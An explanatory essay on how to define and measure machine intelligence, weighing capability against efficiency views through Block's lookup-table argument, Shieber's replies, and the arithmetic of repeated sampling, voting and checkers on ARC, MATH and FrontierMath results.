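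### The view in practice

Nobody can measure Υ, so people who take this view use cruder definitions. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper also co-written by Legg, contains the best-known scale. It rates systems on performance and generality. The performance levels are "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman", and they are defined by comparison with human performance. "Competent" means about as good as the median person. A chess program can be "superhuman" in a narrow field while a chatbot is only "emerging" as a general system.

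The scale rests on six principles, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists in its summary. The first is to focus on capabilities, not processes, so how a system arrives at its answers has no bearing on its level. Another is to focus on potential, not deployment, so a system can count as general before anyone has put it to work, and presumably even if doing so would be too expensive.

The scale can't yet settle how much computation a system may use during testing, because it doesn't come with a test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, points out that Morris and colleagues state requirements for future benchmarks but don't supply a set of tasks that anyone could run. Google DeepMind has since started on such a set with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes comparing systems with people across a range of cognitive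 abilities.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a capability definition too, since it concerns what the systems get done. But work has economic value because somebody will pay for it. A system that drafts better contracts than a lawyer but costs a hundred times as much outperforms the lawyer on quality and can't compete on price. Similarly, whether the o3 preview outperformed people on ARC puzzles depends on whether one compares their answers or their costs.

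OpenAI's reporting is less ambiguous. According to a note under the results in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of one of its recent models, the scores are the maximum at any effort setting. This fits the capability view, because the system is credited with its best result regardless of which setting produced it. But OpenAI also promotes the model's speed on the same page. On a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, while the previous model scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. OpenAI evidently values speed as well as the score.

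### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that can use ever more computing have, over the history of AI, beaten methods that build in researchers' knowledge of the problem. In chess, for example, researchers had hoped that programs would win by understanding the game as people do, but massive search won instead. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that keep improving as computing grows.

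People often cite the essay in defence of expensive search, and Genewein and colleagues spell out an argument for the capability view that builds on it. In this argument, learning is a search through possible models of the world, and planning is a search through possible futures. If intelligence consists of these, then more computing means more search and therefore more intelligence.

Legg and Hutter also say that simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every domain that isn't a toy, including chess. Strong chess engines search selectively, using good estimates of which positions are worth looking at. Exhaustive search would need too much computation long before it reached their level. Breakthroughs have come from making the search more efficient, so on this point Legg and Hutter are close to Chollet.

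Sutton's lesson has some force against the efficiency view. Built-in knowledge narrows a search, but it can also exclude the right answer, and then no amount of computing will find it. A system with strong assumptions may look very efficient on today's problems and be unable to get any further. A system may therefore be using little computation because it is well guided, or because its designers have limited it to a small part of the problem.

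### The case for the view

The most important practical consideration is that consequences follow from what a system does. A patient benefits from a new drug whether the search for it cost a hundred dollars or a million, and an expensive attack harms the owner of a hacked computer as much as a cheap one would.

This is why people who work on AI risk tend to talk about capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends basing policy on specific high-stakes abilities, such as sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, rather than on whether a system has passed some threshold for general intelligence. Similarly, OpenAI announced that Astra's skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework, and it restricted what the public version will do. On a test of reconstructing how a program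 works from its compiled form, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The four-attempt figure matters more to someone defending a network, because an attacker can try again.

The price of search affects the consequences of an ability by limiting who can use it and how often, which is a reason to report the price beside the score. But the price doesn't change what the system can do for someone willing to pay.

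I find this argument convincing about what to watch but much less convincing about what intelligence is, because unintelligent things can have consequences too. A thief who tries every combination of a three-digit lock gets in just as surely as one who guesses that the combination is the owner's birthday. A forecast of harm should include both thieves. But to predict which of them could also open a six-digit lock, we need to know how each one opened the first.

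Another argument is that nobody knows how much computing a human brain uses on an ARC puzzle. ARC Prize pays its human testers for their time, and that pay doesn't measure how many possible rules the brain tried and dropped before one came to mind. A person who sees the answer at once may be doing a great deal of unconscious computing. So the claim that o3 needed far more computing than people do is less certain than the claim that it cost far more money.

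That is a fair warning about comparing people with machines, but the brain may also turn out to need very little computation. The warning doesn't apply to comparisons between two machines. The two o3 runs used the same model, and one used about 170 times as many tokens as the other.

The last argument is that cost depends on hardware and prices. ARC Prize's cost figure for the smaller o3 run fell when the foundation switched price lists, but the switch did not make the preview more intelligent. This seems decisive against including dollars in the definition of intelligence. It is a weaker argument against counting tokens or computing steps, which stay the same when the price changes.

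### Does the view need a budget after all?

The most serious difficulty for the capability view comes from problems for which a checker can tell for certain whether an answer is right. With unlimited computing, a program of a few lines can solve any such problem that has an answer. It goes through every possible string of symbols, shortest first, runs the checker on each and stops when one passes. It would find a 1,000-character mathematical proof, written in an alphabet of 100 symbols, after at most about 10^2000 attempts. No physical computer could make that many attempts, but the objection assumes unlimited computing.

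If intelligence is what a system can do with unlimited computation, this program is as good at proving theorems as the best mathematician who will ever live. On any problem whose solutions can be checked, every system that can fall back on enumeration is as capable as any other. The definition can't distinguish between these systems unless it limits how much computation they can use.

Hutter partly recognized this problem. He notes that unlimited computing would make perfect chess and a large family of hard combinatorial problems trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild. In those cases the agent can't check its answers in advance and has to learn how its surroundings work from limited experience, so enumeration alone would fail even with infinite computing. The capability view can therefore still measure how well a system copes without such checks. But it rates the theorem-proving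 machine and the mathematician as equal at proving theorems, which hardly anyone would accept.

Defenders of the capability view can reply that it credits a system with what it can do on the finite computation it has, however much that is, and not with what it could do on unlimited computation. The enumerating program can't prove anything interesting on any computer that will ever exist, so it has almost no capability. Legg and Hutter's formula fits this reading well because it treats the time limit as part of the agent. Deep Blue with a second per move and Deep Blue with a year per move choose different moves, so they are two different rules π with two different scores.

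People who hold the capability view can agree that a score is incomplete without a budget, which was ARC Prize's argument for publishing costs, without accepting the efficiency view that spending less makes a system more intelligent. They can state the budget as a condition of the test, like the time allowed in an exam, and still rank systems by results alone.

But somebody has to choose the budget, and the choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose system A solves 60% of a set of puzzles at $1 each and 65% at $1,000 each, while system B solves 30% at $1 and 90% at $1,000. A is more capable at the lower price and B at the higher one. Comparing systems by their "maximum at any effort" doesn't avoid the choice, because the maximum covers only the settings the company happens to offer. In the December 2024 test, the maximum was 1,024 samples, and the capability view gives no reason to prefer that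 number to 100 or 100,000.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper from 1995, takes as its ideal the program that does better than any other in its class, where the class depends on the computer it has to run on. This standard rewards making the best use of a given machine, so it excludes AIXI, which no machine can run. Within one class, it ranks programs in the same order as ranking by results. Yudkowsky reached the same position when he stopped dividing by resources and compared minds only on equal terms. The two camps therefore have little left to disagree about when budgets are equal.

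They still differ when budgets are unequal. On the capability view, the larger o3 run was more intelligent than the smaller one, and OpenAI could have raised the score further, at least in principle, by paying for more samples. That is an odd thing to say about intelligence, because if a student gets 60% in ten minutes and 80% in an hour, we don't conclude that she was more intelligent in the longer exam. We think she had more time to show what she could do. To say the same of o3, a defender of the capability view has to attribute the intelligence to the model rather than to each run, and then the evidence for it is the whole curve of scores against budgets, not any single score.

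## The lookup-table argument against judging by results alone

A curve of scores against budgets still shows only results. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that we can never tell from results alone whether a system is intelligent, because a machine could behave exactly like an intelligent person and have no intelligence. His example is an imaginary machine that looks up everything it says.

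### Block's machine

Block starts from the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool, so Block replaces the judge's verdict with a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The definition covers everything a judge could have typed, not only what the judge did type, so a machine can't qualify by luck.

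He then describes a machine that meets the definition. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. An enormous team of programmers goes through all of them and stores in the machine those in which one side always makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine types the fourth sentence of a stored conversation that begins with A, B and C.

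Every reply is sensible, and yet Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". His argument runs:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, then whatever has that capacity is intelligent.
2. The table machine has that capacity.
3. The table machine is not intelligent.
4. So intelligence is more than that capacity, and depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

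Most readers accept the third premise immediately, but Block also gives reasons for it. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and deserves the credit. But if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, Block would count its intelligence as its own, just as a child's intelligence isn't its parents'. He also describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Nobody who knew the method would take the games as evidence of his intelligence.

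In a footnote, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if the table had come into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers. So the machine's reliance on its programmers' intelligence is only part of the problem. Its own processing is also too simple, since all it does is match and copy. Block admits that he can't say how rich the processing would have to be, but his argument needs only one clear case that falls short.

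Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, and sets aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. His argument is therefore only about whether a system thinks, and can't rank two systems that both do.

### What it would show

If Block is right, the capability view is false as a definition. Legg and Hutter's score depends only on which actions an agent chooses, so a table that copied a person's choices would get the same score for as long as the table lasted. Morris and colleagues' principle of judging capabilities, not processes, would also put the table on the same level as the person.

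This doesn't establish the efficiency view, because the table does almost no computing when it answers. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes such tables as a trade, in which enough memory reduces computing to a minimum. Block's machine would be about the most efficient conversationalist possible, measured by computing per reply.

Chollet's 2019 formula handles this case better because it counts information. The table contains the whole solution before any training starts, so its priors are 1 and its generalization difficulty is zero. Its intelligence is therefore zero, for a reason quite close to Block's, which is that the machine hasn't worked anything out.

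### How big the table would be

Suppose the judge types 100 words in all, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. Each word can be any of 10,000, so the number of possible inputs is

10,000^100 = 10^400.

The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. At 20 words, the table would already have 10,000^20 = 10^80 entries, and each further word makes it 10,000 times bigger. Storing all 10^400 entries at one per atom would take about 10^320 universes the size of ours.

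Most of those inputs are gibberish, which a judge could type but usually won't. By a common estimate, English carries about five bits of information per word, as if each word were a choice among 32 instead of 10,000. Counting only plausible English, 100 words give 2^500 possibilities, or about 10^150, so the table would be much smaller but still impossible to build.

A table covering a full hour of conversation would need far more entries. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) allows the judge 500 characters a turn, mostly common words, and calculates about 10^367 possible messages per turn. Over about fifty turns, the number of entries has more than 17,000 digits.

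### Replies from the size of the table

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that a judge can still rule it out.

The first is about sampling. A judge sees only a few conversations, and a machine might have prepared for exactly those. But if the judge picks questions at random from all possible ones, a good record on the sample is strong evidence about the rest. Shieber calculates that a machine that can handle at most half of all possible conversations has less than a 1 in 500 chance of getting more than 75 out of 100 right. With a thousand conversations, its chance of getting more than 750 right is about 1 in 10^27. So a machine that keeps passing has a general capacity.

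The second step is that if a machine has this capacity only through memorizing, it needs a table that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber estimates how much information the universe could hold if every region of the smallest physically meaningful size stored one bit, and rounds up generously to 10^200 bits. At five bits a word, a table of that size could cover only about 140 words of conversation, or less than a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10^1000 times as much, the table would cover only about 800 words.

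A table as big as the universe would also be useless, because signals from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) accounts for this delay, which reduces the longest conversation a lookup table could sustain to about 27 seconds. A table a mile in radius, storing a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, could sustain one for less than six seconds.

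Block had anticipated the objection from size. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, not buildable, because the definition he attacks is a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He also speculates that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, so that the tapes would fit into something the size of a head, with electron-sized creatures doing the recording. Shieber answers that modern physics limits the information in a region however finely matter divides, but Block's main reply doesn't depend on this speculation.

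Block and Shieber are mostly answering different questions. Block asks what intelligence is, and his argument still works against a definition that mentions only behaviour. Shieber asks what an observer may conclude from a good performance, and he seems to be right about that, since no physical lookup table could talk sensibly for five minutes. He doesn't claim that this proves the machine is intelligent, because some other unintelligent method might exist.

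Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) instead uses the table to show that a computer could in principle pass any Turing test of limited length, because the table would be finite. So people who think no computer could ever pass must claim that the time, memory or program length required would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson sees no good evidence for that.

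Aaronson also reports a popular reply to arguments like Block's. A compact, efficient program that passed the test would need concepts and the ability to learn and reason, because otherwise nobody could explain how such a small program passed. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but doesn't commit to it. If it were right, one of two programs with identical behaviour could have a mind while the other didn't, because their sizes grow at different rates.

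### Is the table really unintelligent?

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, agrees that the lookup-table machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. McDermott, a computer scientist, questions Block's verdict that the machine has no more intelligence than a toaster.

McDermott starts with an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha, which he assumes is as intelligent as she is. An automatic optimizer then rewrites the program so that, instead of reading a message and thinking of a reply, it has a separate branch for each possible message, with the reply worked out beforehand. The optimizer does the same for each later turn until it has covered the whole hour. The result is a huge list of if-then statements, which is Block's table. The program's behaviour never changes, and compilers make rewrites of this general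 kind all the time. McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program stops being intelligent, and concludes that nobody can dismiss the table out of hand.

The weak spot is the phrase "worked out beforehand". To find the reply for a branch, the optimizer has to run the model on that message, so the simulated Aunt Bertha does all her thinking before the conversation, and the table records it. McDermott refuses to consider a table that human actors filled by acting out every conversation, because it would only relay the actors' thoughts after a delay. It's hard to see why a table filled by a simulated aunt is any different. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't help much either, since many real differences lack one too.

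The lookup-table construction is useful for showing that the same computation can happen before or after a question arrives. A lookup table does all of it before, while test-time search does a lot of it after.

### From stored answers to search

The programmers build Block's lookup table by brute-force search, going through every conversation that anyone could type and keeping the sensible ones. In test-time search, the system generates candidates only after it gets the question, and it has to choose among them without the programmers' help.

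This removes one of Block's complaints. If a search finds a proof that nobody had written down, no programmer thought of it first, so the machine isn't passing on someone else's cleverness. The complaint may still apply in part to a trained model, which could be repeating a solution from the huge amount of human writing it learned from.

The complaint about simple processing does apply to search, at least when the search is blind. The short program that tries every string of symbols until a proof checker accepts one stores no answers, but its processing is about as elementary as matching and copying. If a table that arose by accident is unintelligent, as Block holds, this program presumably is too, whatever it proves. The argument doesn't apply to o3 in the same way, because the o3 preview reasoned at length within each attempt, which is more than looking up answers or counting through strings.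 Whether its processing is rich enough for Block depends on what happens inside an attempt, so running 1,024 attempts instead of 6 makes no difference.

The need to recognize a good candidate also limits the argument. Suppose someone replaces Block's table with a program that generates random replies and stops at the first sensible one. Some part of the program has to identify sensible replies, which takes an understanding of the conversation. Block therefore couldn't say that the whole program has the intelligence of a toaster without first examining that part. Mathematical proofs are different because, as Aaronson explains, they can be checked line by line, even where finding one might be hopeless. So it is easy to imagine an unintelligent program that searches for proofs, but hard to imagine one that holds a conversation by searching for replies.

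Shieber's reply from physics also applies to blind search, but the limit is time rather than storage. The proof-searching program fits on a page, so it would easily meet his condition on how much a machine can store. But a computer that tried a trillion trillion candidates a second for the whole age of the universe would get through only about 4 × 10^41. That is enough to try every string of ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000, but not every string of eleven. So solving a big enough problem is good evidence against blind search, just as a long enough conversation is good evidence against a lookup table.

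Many problems, including ARC puzzles with short rules, are small enough to solve by brute-force search, so an observer also needs to know how many candidates the system could try. In a conversation, the judge's patience somewhat limits how much computing the system can do. On a test like ARC, elapsed time is a poor measure of computing because attempts can run in parallel.

Shieber's sampling argument applies almost unchanged to tests like ARC, including its main condition that the machine must not know the questions in advance. He compares breaking this condition to a "cooked demo", in which the person asking sticks to topics the program can handle. Hidden test sets matter so much because a table of answers to 100 particular puzzles would fit on any phone, even though no table could cover every possible ARC puzzle. The smaller o3 run scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles, which is almost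 exactly Shieber's worked example. If those puzzles were a fair sample of their kind and the model hadn't seen them, a system able to solve no more than half of such puzzles would have had less than a 1 in 500 chance of doing so well. That is good evidence of a general ability at ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how the system solved them.

An obvious repair to the capability view is to add an efficiency condition. In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett, drawing on Newell and Simon, urged Block to define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly *without an exponential explosion of search*. Block replies that this concedes his point, since it makes intelligence depend on what goes on inside. He also thinks the condition is ambiguous. If a system only has to put off the explosion for long enough, a cleverly compressed table might count as intelligent on a short test. If a system has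 to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not count as intelligent, because human thinking may also become exponentially harder as problems grow and work only because everyday problems are short enough. A search that needs steeply more computation as problems get harder could be in the same position, so the steep increase alone doesn't show that the search is unintelligent.

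## What repeated sampling can add to a model

An observer who knows how many candidates a system tried can work out how much of its success could have come from trying often. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and

P(at least one of N is right) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

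With 1,024 attempts, the number in the larger o3 run, the formula gives:

| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that at least one of 1,024 is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.997% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

In the last row, 1,024 attempts are about 1,024 times as likely to succeed as one. The ratio can't be higher, because the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is at most the sum of their separate chances, Np, even if the attempts aren't independent. Since 1,024 is ten doublings, 1,024 attempts add at most 10 bits, the unit Yudkowsky uses to measure how rare an outcome is.

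An ARC puzzle with a 10 by 10 output grid in ten colours has 10^100 possible answers, so picking out the right one takes 332 bits. Filling the grid at random 1,024 times would succeed with a probability of about 10^−97. To have an even chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts, a model needs to be right about once in 1,500 attempts. Such a model already supplies about 322 of the 332 bits, and repeated sampling adds the other ten.

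### Two corrections to the 332 bits

The comparison makes the model look better than it should, because almost all of those fillings are random speckle that nobody would consider. Counting rules is fairer. With the 100 basic operations from the discussion of blind search, picking out a chain of three operations takes 20 bits and picking out a chain of eight takes 53. Ten bits is half of what a three-step rule needs and a fifth of what an eight-step rule needs. Even this count leaves out the considerable guidance that went into choosing the 100 operations.

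A second correction is that one sample can contain a search of its own. The limit applies to what repetition adds, and p already includes whatever the model gained by trying things out within a sample. Each o3 sample had about 56,000 tokens, enough to propose a rule, test it on the examples and drop it. *ARC Prize 2025* quotes reasoning of this kind from a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, which finds that its solution breaks one of the puzzle's conditions and looks for alternatives. The amount of such reasoning varies widely. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while the company's Deep Think mode used 138,000.

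Reasoning at length can solve problems that repeated short attempts can't. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem in which a network consists of two separate, identical pieces, and the solver has to say which of two points is connected to a starting point. If each piece is a single path of 100 links and the solver can look up the neighbours of one point at a time, it can always find the answer with 99 lookups. With 49 or fewer, it is right exactly half the time, so a vote among a million such attempts is still no better than a guess.

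The proof is about an idealised solver, but Mirtaheri and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested language models on a related kind of network. Over part of the range, a model that reasoned for slightly less time needed far more attempts to make up for it.

Other comparisons on equal budgets mostly agree. In *L1* (2025), a study of how to control the length of a model's reasoning, voting among several samples almost always did worse than one longer chain of reasoning with the same number of tokens, though voting still helped some models considerably. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that on long step-by-step tasks, voting over short answers gave one of Google's small Gemma models only a marginal gain, far less than reasoning did. It also notes that voting has been highly competitive in mathematics and common-sense reasoning, so the result depends on the task.

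### Picking the answer

The formula gives the chance that a right answer turns up somewhere among the samples. The system still has to pick it out, and whatever does the picking is the selector, whether a checker, a majority vote or a second model. These four cases show how much depends on the selector:

| Selector | Right answer's share of samples | Wrong answers | Success with 1 sample | Success with 1,024 samples |
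|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 1% | any | 1% | 99.997% |
| Majority vote | 5% | 95 different ones, 1% each | 5% | almost 100% |
| Majority vote | 30% | one with 40%, the rest scattered | 30% | under 0.01% |
| Random pick | 30% | any | 30% | 30% |

A checker needs only one right sample. A vote needs the right answer to be the commonest, which doesn't mean that most samples have to be right. In the second row the model is wrong 95% of the time and the vote still succeeds, because the errors are scattered. In the third row the model is right six times as often and the vote almost always fails, because one wrong answer is more popular. Drawing more samples then makes the failure more certain. With a random pick, extra samples make no difference at all. (A test that allows two guesses is more forgiving, since a system can submit the two commonest answers. That would rescue the third row.)

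As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the "modal ceiling" in *When More Sampling Hurts*. They measured it on 500 competition mathematics problems, using 256 samples per problem from a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 samples was right on 88% of the problems, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. More than half of the problems the vote got right were ones on which most of the model's samples were wrong, as in the second row of the table.

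Voting can also fail when a question has several right answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of samples are split evenly among four right answers and the other 40% agree on one wrong answer. Each right answer gets 15% of the vote, so the wrong one wins. A perfect checker would find a right answer among eight samples 99.9% of the time. This problem doesn't affect ARC puzzles, which accept only one grid, but it does affect tasks such as writing a proof or a program, where two right answers are rarely identical.

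Some researchers poll different models instead of polling one model many times, hoping that the models will make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) proposes this for problems without a checker and treats the independence of the models' errors as decisive. But different models can make the same mistakes. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

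Many checkers also make mistakes. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is right, and a checker accepts all right answers but also 1% of wrong ones. Among 1,024 samples, it will accept about one right answer and ten wrong ones, so an accepted answer picked at random is right about 9% of the time. Drawing 100 times as many samples doesn't change that proportion.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurements of repeated sampling. It tested models on grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics (the MATH set), formal proofs, programming contests and real issues reported in software projects. Most models made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, but only 250 at each software issue because those attempts were long. The main measure was coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved.

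Coverage rose with the number of attempts on all five sets. On the software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2's coverage went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. The same tests picked out the successful attempts and graded them, so a programmer without such tests couldn't get the whole gain. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the issues had unreliable tests, which could give different results on the same solution.

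Five attempts with this cheap model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. So repeated sampling isn't always more expensive, and someone who ranks systems by cost might prefer it.

The gains were much smaller without a checker. On MATH, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing among the samples by majority vote, by a second model that scored each solution, and by a combination of the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy with any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

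A stronger model narrows the gap because its most common answer is right more often. Bay and Yearick reanalysed the grade-school problems and found that the accuracy of voting levelled off at 87% for Llama-3-8B and 97% for the larger Llama-3-70B.

High coverage is weak evidence of ability when the answers are short. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues marked only the final answers, and a program that guessed random whole numbers below 1,000 would almost certainly hit any particular one in 10,000 tries. Some of Pythia's successes may be lucky guesses like these. To check for such guesses by Llama-3-8B, the researchers read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to right answers on the grade-school problems. More than 90% were sound, including most of those on problems the model rarely got right.

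A lucky guess is much less likely in the programming contests, where an answer is a whole program that has to pass a set of tests. Gemma-2B, another small model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1%. That is about 350 times its starting score, well short of the 10,000 times that the limit allows. None of the Pythia models solved any of these problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia saw too little code in training.

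### Why the curves are so straight

On many of these problem sets, each tenfold increase in samples raised coverage by a roughly constant number of percentage points. That is odd because, under the formula, the chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with more samples, so a problem should go from almost never solved to almost always solved fairly quickly.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that failure does fall exponentially on individual problems. The slow overall rise comes from the mixture of difficulties, and in particular from a long tail of problems with a tiny chance of success per attempt. Five problems are enough to show how. Suppose the model solves them with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000:

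| Samples | Average coverage over the five problems |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 75% |

Each tenfold increase in samples lets the model solve roughly one more problem, so coverage rises by about 20 points. The size of this gain depends on how many problems there are at each level of difficulty.

Putting a test's average score into the formula is therefore a mistake. With the average success rate of 2.2% here, the formula gives 89% coverage after 100 samples, but the true figure is 35%.

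Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes exponentially rising costs for steady gains as the characteristic signature of brute force, and uses *Large Language Monkeys* as its example of actual brute force. It adds that refined methods sometimes have exponential costs too, so the shape of the curve isn't enough to identify the method. With the five problems, the curve is straight because of how the difficulties are spread out, and it would be just as straight for a well-guided model working on harder problems.

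The straight line also levels off eventually. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers are too long to guess. One run solved 29% of the problems, and all 32 together solved 46%. Going from one run to two added 5.4 points, while the last doubling added only 1.5, and Epoch AI estimated that the total would stay below 50% with more runs. It then picked ten unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each, but none were solved.

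Epoch AI points out that such a test can't distinguish an impossible problem from one the model is very unlikely to solve, and illustrates this with a rough calculation. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and the model needs about 709 samples for an even chance of solving the problem. With 20 steps it would need about 727,000. A model that got each step right 80% of the time would need only about 60 samples for the 20-step problem. Real steps aren't independent coin tosses, but the gap between the two models widens as problems get longer, as in the best case for the efficiency view, while 1,024 samples never add more than 10 bits.

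GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model, scored 50% on the same problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI had expected the score from repeated runs of GPT-5 to level off at or below 50%.

### Enumerating rules for ARC puzzles

A solver that writes its rule for an ARC puzzle as a program can partly check the rule against the puzzle's example pairs, and the entrants to the first ARC competition in 2020 relied on this. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 913 teams took part, and the winner searched by brute force through programs built from a library of hand-written grid operations. It solved 20% of the hidden puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no entry based on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, scored above 1%. The best single brute-force entry later reached 40%.

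Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved if at least one team solved it. This is good evidence that this kind of search could find the rules for about half of the puzzles. It is weaker evidence that a blind search could have scored 49%, although the figure is often read that way. A system built from all the entries would also have to choose between their answers on every puzzle, and it might not choose well.

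### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, who usually writes about AI safety, replaced the hand-written library with a language model. His method, which he describes in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), has four steps:

1. GPT-4o sees the puzzle as images and as text, reasons about the rule and writes a Python program for it. It does this about 5,000 times per puzzle.
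2. The method picks the 12 most promising programs that fail on the examples, shows GPT-4o what they got wrong, and asks for corrections, about 3,000 in all.
3. It keeps the programs that get every example right.
4. These programs vote on the test grid, and the three commonest answers become the guesses.

The method solved 50% of a sample of 100 puzzles from the public evaluation set, with a margin of error of about five points. ARC Prize later verified a version that used 2,048 programs per puzzle, according to its report on OpenAI's o1 model. Chollet and colleagues report that this version scored 43% on the semi-private set and 42% on the public one, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 5% and 9%. The version's similar scores on the two sets make it unlikely that GPT-4o had memorised the public puzzles.

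Each doubling of the number of samples added about three points. Greenblatt used that slope to estimate how much the other parts of the method contributed. With his first prompt alone, he would have needed about 1.5 million samples to reach 50%, and with his best prompt alone, about 100,000. He used around 8,000. Better prompts and the correction step therefore cut the number of samples needed by a factor of roughly 180. These estimates extrapolate far beyond anything he ran, so the exact factor is uncertain, but only a very large error would make sampling the main source of the gain.

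The correction step matters most here because the 10-bit limit assumes that p is the same on every attempt, as it is in plain repeated sampling. When the model sees how an earlier program failed, its chance of success on the next attempt can go up, so the search is guided between samples as well as within them. The method has since become common. ARC Prize verified a similar loop, which the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro. It raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle.

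Greenblatt thinks his result shows that GPT-4o learns at least a little about each puzzle from the examples in its prompt. Choosing the best of 6,000 random Python programs "would not work", he writes, so the programs GPT-4o writes must already be close to the right one. In the discussion below his post, a commenter quotes Chollet's view that generating and checking many programs is program search, and that a deep learning model helps by directing the search to the right part of the space of programs. Greenblatt and Chollet agree that the model guides the search, but they differ over whether the credit belongs to the language model or to the combination of model and checker.

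The model's share is less impressive when compared with brute-force search over hand-written operations, which had a best score of 40% on the fully private set. That is close to Greenblatt's 43% on the semi-private set, and Greenblatt used over 1,000 times as much computing per puzzle as earlier work. A human-made library could evidently guide a search about as well as GPT-4o could. Greenblatt also contributed considerably himself, spending six days on the method, much of it on worked examples and better ways of showing the grids.

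### Dividing the credit

The model determines p, the chance that a single sample is correct, and so determines which problems repeated sampling can solve. If p is zero, as it may have been for Pythia on the programming contests, neither a larger budget nor a better selector will help. The people who write the prompts, the operations or the correction step also raise p, and a score doesn't show how much of the result is due to them rather than the model.

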